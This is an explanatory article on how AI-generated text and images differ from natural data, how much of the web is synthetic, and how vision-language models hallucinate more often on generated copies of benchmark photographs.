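# How AI-generated data can mislead AI models built for natural data

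## Natural data, synthetic data and the models between them

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers by running an automatic procedure over a large collection of examples, called the training data, until the function gives good outputs on them. People then apply the model to new inputs, such as a photograph to caption or a question to answer. For most of the field's history, both the training data and the inputs came from cameras, microphones or human writers.

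*Natural data* are recorded from the world or written by people without using a generative model. *Synthetic data*, or AI-generated data, are the output of a generative model, such as an essay from ChatGPT or a picture from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The model that produced them is their *generator*. Pictures that a graphics engine computes from a 3D scene, as in a video game, are *rendered*. Many papers also call these synthetic data, although no generative model is involved.

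Text can be hard to label as natural or synthetic. A person may draft a page, have a chatbot tidy it and then rewrite half of the result. In Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), Stefano Soatto, a computer scientist at UCLA and a vice president at Amazon Web Services, calls the relation between human and AI writing "a symbiosis more than a dichotomy". Anyone who counts synthetic text has to decide how to classify such pages, and the counts below depend on that decision.

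### What "built for natural data" means

Gao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *AIGCs Confuse AI Too*, argue that natural data shaped the training data, architecture and training process of current vision-language models (models that take images and text and answer in text). These models learned mostly from photographs with captions. Developers try many designs for the parts that turn an image into numbers a language model can use, and they keep the designs that score well on benchmarks, which have mostly consisted of photographs. During training, developers often crop, flip or recolour the images so that the model learns to ignore such changes, which are the kind that cameras and photographers produce. An image generator may leave different kinds of traces, and cropping and recolouring do not prepare a model for them.

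The assumption that a captioning model's input will be a photograph is implicit, and nothing in the model enforces it. The model computes a caption for any grid of pixels, wherever the pixels came from.

Researchers usually treat data as draws from a probability distribution. Let x be an input and y the correct output for it. The training examples are draws from p_train(x, y), which gives the probability of each pair of input and correct output. The cases on which people later use the model are draws from p_test(x, y). Training makes the average error small under p_train. If p_test is the same distribution, the error on held-out examples from p_train is a good estimate of the error in use. If the two distributions differ, which is called a *distribution shift*, that estimate is no longer reliable. The model may still work well, but confirming this requires testing it on examples from p_test.

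Any such distribution splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

The factor p(x) describes which inputs are common, and p(y | x) describes which output is correct for a given input. In covariate shift, the simplest kind of shift, only p(x) changes. For example, the correct answer to "Is there a dog in this picture?" is yes for both a photograph and a generated picture of a dog on a sofa. Moving from photographs to generated pictures changes which pictures are common, but not which answer is correct for a given picture.

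It may seem odd that this could do any harm. A model that had learned the rule perfectly, for every possible picture, would indeed suffer no harm at all. Real models learn an approximation. Write L(x) for the model's expected error on input x. The average error in use is then

Σ p_test(x) · L(x), summed over all inputs x.

Training lowered L(x) where p_train(x) is large, because errors there add the most to the average loss. Training barely constrained L(x) where p_train(x) is close to zero, so its value there is partly due to chance. A generator that puts many of its pictures in that region exposes errors that no test on photographs would have found, even if its pictures look ordinary.

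Synthetic data can also change p(y | x). If the question is "Did this street flood?", a photograph of the flooded street is good evidence that it did, but a generated picture with similar content is no evidence. Similarly, when the generator supplies the answers as well as the inputs for training, p_train(y | x) is the distribution of the generator's answers, including its mistakes.

### Four combinations of training and use

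Gao and colleagues list the four ways to combine natural and synthetic data, and research on the subject fits fairly well into these categories.

- **Natural to natural.** Developers train on natural data and users apply the model to natural data. This is the case that most research has addressed, and on many laboratory benchmarks models come close to human performance or pass it. Shifts still occur here (a new camera, a different hospital), but generators do not cause them.
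- **Natural to synthetic.** A model trained on natural data receives generated inputs. Gao and colleagues' own experiment belongs here: vision-language models generally made more mistakes about the contents of generated pictures than about photographs of matching scenes. So does the question of how a search engine built for human writing ranks text from a chatbot.
- **Synthetic to natural.** Developers train on generated data, and users apply the model to the natural world. One example from Gao and colleagues is ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT that developers used to train other language models. They expect this practice to grow, since synthetic data can fill gaps that natural data leave.
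- **Synthetic to synthetic.** Generated data stand on both sides.

Natural to synthetic and synthetic to natural are distribution shifts by construction. Gao and colleagues call them "Natural-Synthetic O.O.D.", where O.O.D. stands for out-of-distribution. Synthetic to synthetic is also a shift when a model is trained on one generator's output and applied to another's, because generators differ from each other. A single unchanging generator would involve no shift, but developers replace generators often. Gao and colleagues add that developers should consider mixing some natural data into the training set even in the synthetic-to-synthetic case.

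The scheme treats a dataset as wholly natural or wholly synthetic, but a crawl of today's web contains both, usually without labels. *Contamination* is the presence of unlabelled synthetic items in a dataset that its users assume to be natural. The owner of a contaminated dataset may not know which of the four cases applies. The scheme also describes only a single round of training. A generator may itself have learned from the output of an earlier generator, in which case synthetic to natural is one step in a series, and errors can build up from one step to the next.

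### Two separate questions

Most public discussion of generated content is about whether people can tell that an item is fake. The technical field of *forgery detection* addresses this concern by deciding whether an item is synthetic or manipulated, usually to inform a person. The concern is well founded, since people trying to recognise generated images were wrong about 40% of the time in a 2023 test by Zeyu Lu and colleagues, cited by Gao and colleagues.

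Whether a generated item deceives people is a separate question from whether it changes what a model does or learns. Even if every shopper takes a generated product photo for real, a captioning model may or may not describe it as it would a real photograph. If a publisher prints "written by AI" on a textbook's cover, no reader is deceived, but a language model trained on the text still learns whatever regularities the generator put there. In 2024, Gao and colleagues described the effect of generated data on models as largely unexplored compared with work on forgery.

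### How much synthetic text is on the web

The practical importance of this depends partly on how often models process generated data. For text, this happens mainly through the web, because developers train language models on crawled pages, and search engines and chatbots pass live pages to models as input. Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor quoted in Axios's *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), attributes these models' abilities to all the information that people put on the web without the models' help, and wonders what will fuel later models if people stop creating knowledge independently.

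Four studies have estimated the synthetic share of web text. They are *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, a US research institute; *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Imperial College London, the Internet Archive and Stanford; *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, from the marketing agency Graphite; and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which has the newest estimate, from October. All except Dolezal and colleagues' study sampled Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that takes a snapshot of the publicly accessible web about once a month and is a major source of training text. All four relied on automatic detectors, which sometimes label human text as AI-generated and AI-generated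 text as human.

| Estimate | Pages in the sample | What counted as AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age, July 2026 | Detector score of 0.2 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues, dated pages | Those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release | The same | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages new to the Internet Archive, by mid-2025 | AI-generated or AI-assisted | About 35% |
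| Graphite | New English articles and list articles, first quarter of 2026 | Mostly AI-generated | 49.9% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age and language with at least 500 characters of text, August 2026 | AI-generated or AI-edited, corrected for detector error | About 24% (English only: 32.8%) |

Much of the spread comes from the difference between all the pages on the web and the newly added ones. Bestvater and colleagues drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. Many of those pages are older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30, 2022, so a chatbot could not have written them. Excluding these older pages raises the share from 10% to 35%.

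That 35% comes only from newer pages with a publication date in their code, which are not a random sample of the newer web. According to Pew Research Center's methodology for *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, only about 10% to 15% of the pages in a crawl have such a date. That leaves 1,000 to 1,500 of the 10,000 pages, and fewer after the older ones are excluded. Software for news sites and blogs tends to add a date automatically, while a plumber's home page or a shop's product listing often has none. AI use probably differs between these kinds of page, so the share among undated pages could be much higher or lower.

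Dolezal and colleagues avoided the problem by using the date the Internet Archive first stored a page as a proxy for its publication date. They sampled 33 months, from August 2022 to May 2025, fetched the oldest stored copy of each page and ran the detector on its longest paragraph, discarding pages where that paragraph had fewer than 100 words. Pew Research Center presents the match between the two figures of 35% as broad support for its own result, but this support is weakened because the figures are more than a year apart and the share was rising in between. On Pew's own measure, it rose from 5.5% of .com pages in early 2025 to 9.4% in early 2026.

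Graphite's count was narrower, covering 55,400 articles and list articles that each had a publication date, at least 100 words and code marking them as articles for search engines. Companies publish pages like these in bulk to attract search traffic, so a high share is no surprise. Axios notes that some paywalled sites, where the writing is presumably human, block Common Crawl, which also biases the share upward.

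The two estimates hardest to reconcile are the 10% of Bestvater and colleagues and the 32.8% of Visokay and colleagues. Both concern English pages of any age in Common Crawl, one month apart, and both groups used the same open detector. Visokay and colleagues object that the 10% is based on raw detector flags, without correction for errors. The objection is fair but doesn't explain the whole gap. For a true share of a third to appear as a tenth, the detector would have to miss about seven in ten AI pages, but it missed at most about a third on the English benchmarks that Visokay and colleagues used for calibration. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in method. Visokay and colleagues chose the detector's cut-off by another rule, removed menus and other boilerplate, and excluded very short pages. Until someone runs both procedures on the same pages, the evidence for English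 supports little more than a range of a tenth to a third.

The two studies do agree on which kinds of site have more synthetic text. Visokay and colleagues estimate 29.5% for .com pages against roughly 6% for .edu and .gov, and Bestvater and colleagues found the same order at lower levels. Visokay and colleagues also ranked sites by how many important sites link to them. They found AI text on 11.6% of pages from the few hundred best-linked domains, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked 90% of domains, which are largely small businesses and personal sites. So a developer who favours well-linked sources collects less synthetic text than one who takes pages at random, and neither can work out their share from a headline figure. All of these estimates count pages, and a page on which a chatbot polished two paragraphs can count the same as one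 it wrote outright, except in Graphite's estimate, which looks for articles that are mostly AI-generated.

Whether the AI-generated share of the web is still growing depends on whether one counts new articles or all pages. Graphite found that AI articles made up 36% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years, and have stayed near half since early 2025. Yet Visokay and colleagues estimate that the AI share of all pages grew by 8.1 percentage points a year after January 2025, up from 4.6 in the two years before. Some growth is to be expected even when the mix of new pages is constant, because new pages keep displacing old ones, but this doesn't explain why the growth sped up. The most likely reason is that AI text is spreading through pages that Graphite's filter leaves out. Nearly four-fifths of the increase since late 2021 came from the less-linked sites, where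 businesses such as dog-walking services and roofing contractors outnumber publishers.

These figures are all for text. Dolezal and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that studies on the same scale were urgently needed for images, audio and video.

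## How generated data differ from natural data in ways people miss

Generated data differ from natural data in three main ways, and a model can be sensitive to any of them. *Low-level traces* are regularities in fine detail that people rarely notice, such as a faint repeating pattern in the pixels of a picture. *Missing tails* are a property of a whole collection. The *tail* of a distribution consists of its rare cases, each improbable but together often important, and generators tend to produce fewer of them than natural data contain. *Errors of content* are mistakes in a single item, such as a hand with six fingers or a date that is off by a century. A careful viewer can find these errors but can't detect a missing tail by examining one item, because that item may be normal.

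### How a language model picks words

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software around the model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Developers rarely use a model's token probabilities unchanged. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) compared several ways of drawing tokens from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. When they drew from the full distribution, the text drifted into nonsense, and one passage about stranded whales contained the made-up word "umidauda". They attributed this to the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together come up too often. When they always took the most probable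 token instead, about 74% of the passages ended in a repeating loop.

Two settings give something in between. *Temperature*, written t, changes how much differences between the scores matter. If u_i is the score of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(u_i / t) / Σ_j exp(u_j / t)

A temperature below 1 makes the most probable tokens more probable and rare ones rarer. *Top-p sampling*, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed, removes rare tokens entirely. It sorts the tokens from most to least probable, keeps the shortest list whose probabilities add up to at least p, and scales up the kept probabilities so that they total 1.

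Suppose there are only five possible tokens:

| Token | Model's probability | With temperature 0.7 | With top-p of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.591 | 0.526 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.285 | 0.316 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.106 | 0.158 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.016 | 0 |
| E | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Entropy | 1.68 bits | 1.42 bits | 1.43 bits |

A and B add up to 0.8, which is short of 0.9, so top-p also keeps C, bringing the total to 0.95. It removes D and E, which hold the other 5% of the probability. The bottom row is the entropy, −Σ p · log₂ p, which measures how unpredictable the draw is. Both settings lower it by about the same amount, but token E still appears about once in 450 draws at temperature 0.7 and never appears under top-p.

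The cut applies at every token. If it always removed five percent of the probability, as it does in this step, a 200-token passage from the full distribution would contain ten of the removed tokens on average, while a passage from the truncated distribution would contain none.

Many of the tokens that truncation deletes are mistakes, which is why it works. Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues (2023) proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution. But truncation also deletes good words. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives the example of a text that begins "My name". GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96, so a top-p of 0.95 deletes "was", although plenty of people have written "My name was".

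### Perplexity

*Perplexity* measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens, t_1 to t_N, it is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log P(t_i | t_1, …, t_(i−1)) ), summed over all N tokens.

A perplexity of k means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among k equally likely tokens, as *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) explains. A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token in the text a probability of 1.

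Rare tokens add the most to the sum, so deleting them lowers the perplexity. In the five-token example, perplexity falls from about 3.2 for text from the full distribution to about 2.8 for text from the truncated one, with both scored using the original probabilities.

Holtzman and colleagues measured how predictable text is by its perplexity under GPT-2, where lower means more predictable. Human text scored 12.4. GPT-2's own text scored 6.9 when each token was drawn from the 40 most probable, 22.7 when drawn from the full distribution, and 13.1 with top-p sampling at 0.95. So generated text isn't always more predictable than human text. Its predictability depends on the sampling settings, and on the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

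Generated text usually has lower perplexity than human text. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports average GPT-2 perplexities of 30.2 for machine text and 40.0 for human text, but scores in both groups vary so much that a single text's score is weak evidence of its origin. The result also depends on which model scores the text. In *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026), models scored text that they had generated themselves. Text that a model wrote with little human input often had the lowest perplexity, human text generally scored higher, and human text that the model had revised fell in between. These differences matter for search because some retrieval systems favour text with low perplexity.

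Matching the perplexity of human text doesn't make generated text human-like either. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) describes a way to produce bad text with normal perplexity. The software picks the first 15% of the tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, then picks the remaining tokens to bring the running perplexity as close as possible to that of human text.

Generated text is predictable, yet within a single text its vocabulary is often more varied than that of human writing. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) compared 120 texts by language models with 240 by people. On a measure of vocabulary variety that adjusts for length, the models' texts averaged 43.0 and the human texts 38.5. Studies disagree about whether generated text also contains fewer repeated strings, which would make it harder to compress. *Ontological Instability and Statistical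 Amplification* found that machine text compresses less well than human text, while *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) found that it compresses better. Length may explain part of the disagreement, since the second study also found that generated text becomes more compressible as it gets longer and that human text doesn't.

### What chatbot training does to variety

A *base model* has only learned to continue text. Developers turn it into a chatbot by training it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then usually on preferences. In preference training, people or another model compare two answers, and the training makes the preferred kind more probable.

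Preference training turns mild preferences into near-rules, as *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows. The common methods penalise the model for moving away from its earlier version, the one before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the earlier version uses two synonyms equally often, and 60% of raters prefer the first. At the optimum, the odds of the first synonym are (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β). Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. Even at 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model writes the first synonym 98% of the time. Raters' tastes can add to this. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters tend to favour conventional answers even when the alternatives are equally correct.

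Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the narrowing as the effective number of plausible next tokens in *LLM Probability Concentration*. In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, chatbot training reduced this number by a factor of two to five overall, and at the start of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2. Top-p has almost nothing left to remove at 1.2, so a modern chatbot's training probably affects the variety of its output more than the sampling settings do.

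Supervised fine-tuning may reduce variety more than preference training does, though. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks the loss through Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers publish the intermediate versions, by measuring how much 16 answers to the same prompt differ in meaning. Averaged over 15 tasks, the two final chatbots kept only 38% and 34% of the base model's variety. In the one that reasons at length before answering, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the variety and preference training only 4%. In the one that answers directly, they removed 38% and 23%. The reasoning model was trained on solutions written by just two other models, so synthetic data may have caused much of its loss.

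Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, and losing those is not a problem. But when Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the drop in variety remained on one coding test and 83% on a test of following instructions.

Their results for stories show why readers can easily overlook a loss of variety in meaning. After training, the reasoning model's variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on their scale, while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. An AI judge preferred its stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Someone who reads one story from each model sees better writing in richer language, and would have to read many to notice how similar the reasoning model's stories are.

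It is less clear how narrow current chatbots are compared with people. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same question exceeded 0.8, whereas answers to unrelated questions score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated questions are too easy a comparison, because any two answers to the same question share a topic and a format. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers expressing different ideas also exceed 0.8.

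The objection weakens the original claim but doesn't refute it. By Schaeffer and colleagues' own count, the original same-question pairs exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as their different-idea pairs. When they asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. But neither group collected human answers to the same questions, and people often compare time to a river too. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models, on some datasets, produce more variety than the texts they are meant to match.

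Chatbots also make human writing more uniform when they edit it. For *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories. All three changed the style in the same direction on all 13 of his measures, using fewer contractions and first-person pronouns, longer words and a more varied vocabulary. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice made the changes about a third smaller but didn't reverse them. The meaning stayed largely the same, so an author who checks the edited story for accuracy would find little to correct.

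### Traces that image generators leave in pixels

Many image generators are *latent diffusion models*, which work on a compressed version of the picture. An encoder learns to turn pictures into a small grid of numbers, the latent, and a decoder learns to turn the grid back into pixels. Another network learns to remove noise from these grids. To make a new picture, the generator starts with a grid of pure noise, removes the noise in steps guided by the prompt, and passes the result to the decoder. In the generator FLUX, each cell of the grid corresponds to a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, according to *Your Latent Mask is Wrong* (2025).

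Mathematically, a picture is a sum of wave patterns, and its *frequency spectrum* shows how strong each one is. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, while high frequencies carry edges, fine texture and camera noise. When a network turns a small grid into a large picture, which is called *upsampling*, it fills in the missing pixels using the same learned rule at every position. This can leave a weak pattern that repeats at a fixed distance and appears as sharp peaks in the spectrum.

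Researchers first studied these peaks in generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators before diffusion models. *Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (2023) then found similar peaks in pictures from diffusion models, along with differences from photographs at medium and high frequencies.

The decoder leaves its own trace. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) isolated it by passing real photographs through the encoder and decoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, with no diffusion in between. The reconstruction error was larger for photographs with more fine detail (correlation 0.94). If someone uses such a model to remove a lamp post from one corner of a photograph, the decoder redraws the whole picture, so the trace also appears in the parts the person left alone. The edited photograph then has the pixel statistics of a generated image, even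 though its content is almost entirely natural.

The denoising network probably smooths the picture further. Developers train it to minimise squared error, and when several fine textures are equally plausible, the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, which is smoother than any of them. *Order within Chaos* (2026) assumes in its analysis, but does not prove, that generated areas have less fine-scale variation than photographs that have only been through the encoder and decoder.

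### Classifier-free guidance

Diffusion models also lose rare pictures through *classifier-free guidance*, a technique that makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. At each step, the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt (ε_c) and once without it (ε_0). The software then combines the two:

ε = ε_0 + w · (ε_c − ε_0)

The guidance scale is w. At w = 1, the software uses the prediction with the prompt unchanged, and larger values exaggerate the difference the prompt makes. In the idealised theory, the software generates a picture x for a prompt c with probability proportional to p(x) · p(c | x)^w, where p(c | x) is high if the picture clearly fits the prompt. Real generators only approximate this, but the formula shows how guidance affects unusual pictures.

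For the prompt "a dog", suppose that p(c | x) is 0.9 for an ordinary portrait and 0.3 for a picture of a dog half hidden behind a fence. At w = 1, this factor is 3 times as large for the portrait. At w = 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, it is 3^7.5, or about 3,800, times as large. The user gets a picture that clearly shows a dog, which is what most users want. But a collection of generated pictures may contain hardly any half-hidden dogs, which are common in photographs.

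### Errors of content

*Mirage* (Sharma, Garg and Toshniwal, 2025) sorts the visible faults of generated pictures into nine types, including malformed anatomy and physical inconsistencies. In its tests, a Qwen vision-language model correctly labelled as generated 90% of the generated pictures with visible faults, but only 16% of those in Chameleon, a collection that people find very hard to tell from photographs. A Qwen model had also helped to select the faulty pictures, which may have inflated the 90%.

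Even so, the gap is large and suggests that the model relied mainly on errors in the pictures' content. The Chameleon pictures did contain other signals, since a specialised detector recognised 77% of them, although it also mislabelled about a third of the real photographs. Low-level traces could still alter how a vision-language model describes a picture, even if the model cannot use them to tell that the picture is generated.

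### Resizing, recompression and better generators

Pictures on the web have usually been processed. JPEG compression stores fine detail coarsely, and shrinking a picture discards its highest frequencies, so both weaken the low-level traces of AI generation. In *Synthetic Image Verification in the Era of Generative AI*, Tariang, Corvi and colleagues (2024) cropped pictures, resized them to 200 by 200 pixels and compressed them again. Some detectors that rely on the traces then did little better than chance. But the traces can survive ordinary sharing. One detector was almost perfect on Midjourney v5 and DALL·E 3 pictures downloaded from the social network X.

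Processing does not remove the other two kinds of difference. A hand generated with six fingers still has six after the image is shrunk and blurred, and a set of a thousand dog portraits still lacks a dog behind a fence after the images are recompressed.

Better generators have so far changed the low-level traces more than they have removed them. Tariang and colleagues found that three successive versions of DALL·E left very different patterns in the spectrum, while Midjourney v5 left almost the same pattern as the older Latent Diffusion. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* extends its decoder analysis from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to the later SDXL and FLUX.1. Developers could probably reduce the traces. *Image Generation Models* (2026) describes a GAN-era method that penalises the generator during training when the spectrum of its pictures differs from that of real ones.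 But customers judge pictures by eye, so developers have little commercial reason to fix a flaw that customers can't see.

People do notice errors of content, but these have become less common. Early generators often got colours, shadows and perspective wrong, while recent ones can produce pictures with no visible fault. Producing such pictures may still take some work, since according to Sharma and colleagues, the Chameleon pictures involved hundreds of manual adjustments.

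There is no similar reason to expect better generators to restore the missing tails. Truncation, chatbot training and guidance all improve individual outputs partly by making unusual ones rarer. Karouzos and colleagues also tested versions of Olmo 3 that skipped supervised fine-tuning and preference training and went straight to reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding. These versions kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, but their stories beat the base model's only about half the time. Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied answers from existing models just by changing the prompt, so the trade-off is not fixed. But most people who put generated text and pictures on the web need only one good result, so they have little reason to ask for variety.

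## Generated images as input to vision-language models

A vision-language model *hallucinates* when its answer doesn't match the picture, for example when its caption mentions a cat that isn't there. Gao and colleagues tested whether models hallucinate more often on generated pictures than on photographs. The comparison is fair only if both kinds of picture show the same things. An earlier benchmark, *JourneyDB* (2023), offers 4 million generated pictures for testing how well models understand them, but the paper describes synthetic pictures as more varied in content and style than real ones. A low score on it could therefore be due to unusual subjects rather than the generator.

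### Making a generated copy of a photograph

Gao and colleagues made generated copies of photographs. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, captioned each photograph. These captions sometimes listed objects that weren't in the photograph or left out ones that were. Many were also too long for the image generator, Stable Diffusion v1.5, which ignores everything after the first 77 tokens. GPT-3.5 therefore rewrote each caption using human annotations of the photograph's objects, their number and their relationships.

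Stable Diffusion then generated many candidate pictures from the new caption, each from different random noise. Gao and colleagues ran a segmentation program, which outlines and names the objects in a picture, on the candidates and discarded any with objects missing or added. They chose among the rest using two scores. The first came from DreamSim, which estimates how different two pictures look to a person, and they favoured candidates that looked similar to the photograph. The second came from CLIP, a pair of networks, one for pictures and one for text, that OpenAI trained to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors. They favoured candidates whose vector was close to that of the photograph's annotations.

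They made these copies of the photographs in two existing hallucination tests, POPE and AMBER. Each model answered the same questions about a photograph and its copy. Both sets of answers were graded with the answer key that the tests' creators had written for the photographs.

### POPE, AMBER, CHAIR and Cover

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, according to *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. It has 500 pictures and 9,000 questions, in three sets of 3,000. Half the questions in each set are about objects in the picture, and half are about absent objects. In the *random* set, the absent objects are chosen at random. In the *popular* set, they are objects that are common across the dataset. In the *adversarial* set, they are objects that often appear with the ones in the picture, such as a fork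 when the picture shows a plate.

AMBER has 1,004 pictures and 15,200 annotations. Its yes-or-no questions cover the existence of objects, their attributes (number, action and state) and the relations between them. It also asks the model to describe the picture. Let M be the set of objects that the description mentions and A the set of objects that annotators listed for the picture. Two measures score the description:

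CHAIR = (number of objects in M but not in A) / (number of objects in M)

Cover = (number of objects in both M and A) / (number of objects in A)

Suppose a picture contains a dog, a sofa, a lamp and a rug, and the model mentions a dog, a sofa and a cat. CHAIR is 1/3, because one of the three mentioned objects is absent, and Cover is 2/4, because the model mentions two of the four objects present. A model could get a perfect CHAIR of 0 by naming only the most obvious object, but its Cover would be low. *A Survey of State of the Art Large Vision Language Models* (2025) notes that CHAIR also has a per-sentence version.

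### Results

The table gives each score as a percentage, for photographs and then for their generated copies. Lower is better for CHAIR, and higher is better for the other two.

| Model | POPE accuracy (random) | AMBER CHAIR | AMBER Cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (13B) | 70.00 → 66.70 | 14.8 → 17.2 | 59.8 → 49.2 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 60.20 → 58.90 | 22.1 → 22.2 | 49.9 → 45.3 |
| LLaVA-v1 | 62.47 → 60.10 | 11.7 → 14.2 | 49.9 → 47.0 |
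| LLaVA-v1.5 | 90.00 → 84.37 | 7.2 → 12.1 | 50.8 → 43.6 |
| Qwen-VL | 86.07 → 78.37 | 6.8 → 10.0 | 49.3 → 33.8 |

All five models did worse on the generated copies by all three measures, although mPLUG-Owl's CHAIR score barely changed. Gao and colleagues call this pattern *synthetic image-induced hallucination bias*. The two most accurate models lost the most on POPE. mPLUG-Owl and LLaVA-v1 lost less, but they answered "yes" to about 87% of the random questions even for photographs, so their smaller losses reflect how little their answers depended on the image rather than robustness to generated images.

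On POPE, nearly all the extra errors that the two best models made on generated images were missed objects. The published percentages imply that LLaVA-v1.5 missed 132 of the 1,500 objects present in the photographs and 307 in the generated copies, while its false reports of absent objects fell from 168 to 162. Qwen-VL's misses rose from 388 to 608 and its false reports from 30 to 41. Gao and colleagues describe the models as under-confident on generated images, meaning more likely to answer "no".

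Two other models, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-v1, seem instead to have answered "yes" more often about the copies than about the photographs. For both models, the published share of "yes" answers on the copies is incompatible with the published accuracy and F1 score, a measure that combines missed and invented objects. If the accuracy and F1 score are right, MiniGPT-4 answered "yes" to about 75% of the popular questions about copies, compared with 65% for photographs.

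AMBER's existence questions support this reading. They all ask about absent objects, so a model's accuracy on them equals its share of "no" answers. That share fell from 82.8% to 60.2% for the larger MiniGPT-4 and from 16.2% to 5.5% for LLaVA-v1, but rose from 82.5% to 87.4% for Qwen-VL. Gao and colleagues attribute Qwen-VL's apparent improvement to its general tendency to answer "no". So generated pictures led some models to overlook objects and others to report objects that weren't there.

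There were a few other exceptions. LLaVA-v1's accuracy on relations rose from 52.4% to 61.9%, although its F1 score on the same questions fell, and mPLUG-Owl gained 0.2 points on existence.

The results for descriptions were more uniform. A CHAIR of 12.1 means that about one in eight of the objects LLaVA-v1.5 mentioned when describing generated images was not there, compared with one in fourteen for photographs. It also mentioned fewer of the objects that were there, so more thorough descriptions don't explain the extra errors. The gap persisted when Gao and colleagues asked for brief or detailed captions and when they changed the sampling temperature.

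They also argue that longer descriptions widen the gap, but their results are mixed. When they asked for a detailed caption instead of a brief one, the difference in CHAIR between copies and photographs grew from 6.7 to 8.5 points for Qwen-VL and from 2.4 to 3.4 for MiniGPT-4. The difference barely changed for LLaVA-v1.5 and shrank from 2.8 to 0.4 for mPLUG-Owl.

They also found that false objects clustered near the start of descriptions of photographs but were spread evenly through descriptions of copies. The clustering is surprising because *HaloQuest* (Wang, Bingham and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier evidence that hallucinations are likely at the end of a long answer, when the model has run out of meaningful content.

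### Whether the answer key still fits

The experiment's biggest weakness is that it graded answers about the generated copies against the contents of the original photographs. If Stable Diffusion left out a fork and the model correctly answered that there was no fork, the test counted the answer as an error. LLaVA-v1.5's 175 additional misses on POPE are about 12% of the objects that were supposed to be present. If the copies lacked that many, missing objects could account for the whole drop.

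The segmentation filter should have caught most such copies, but segmentation programs make mistakes, especially with small or half-hidden objects. The filter also checks only for missing and added objects, so it can't detect whether a dog is standing or sitting. Choosing copies that resemble the photograph makes such mismatches rarer but doesn't rule them out. Some of the largest drops were on questions about details like these. Qwen-VL's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 70.1% on attributes and from 71.5% to 55.8% on relations. Gao and colleagues conclude that attributes are the main source of the extra errors on yes-or-no questions, but part of this effect may come from copies that don't match the photographs.

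A later study, *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), used the newer generator FLUX to edit photographs for a hallucination test. People then checked whether each edit had worked, whether the picture had visible defects and whether the rest of the scene was intact. Only 502 of 2,000 pictures passed. Inserting a specific unexpected object is harder than copying a scene, so the failure rate for Gao and colleagues' copies was probably lower, but there is no reason to think it was close to zero.

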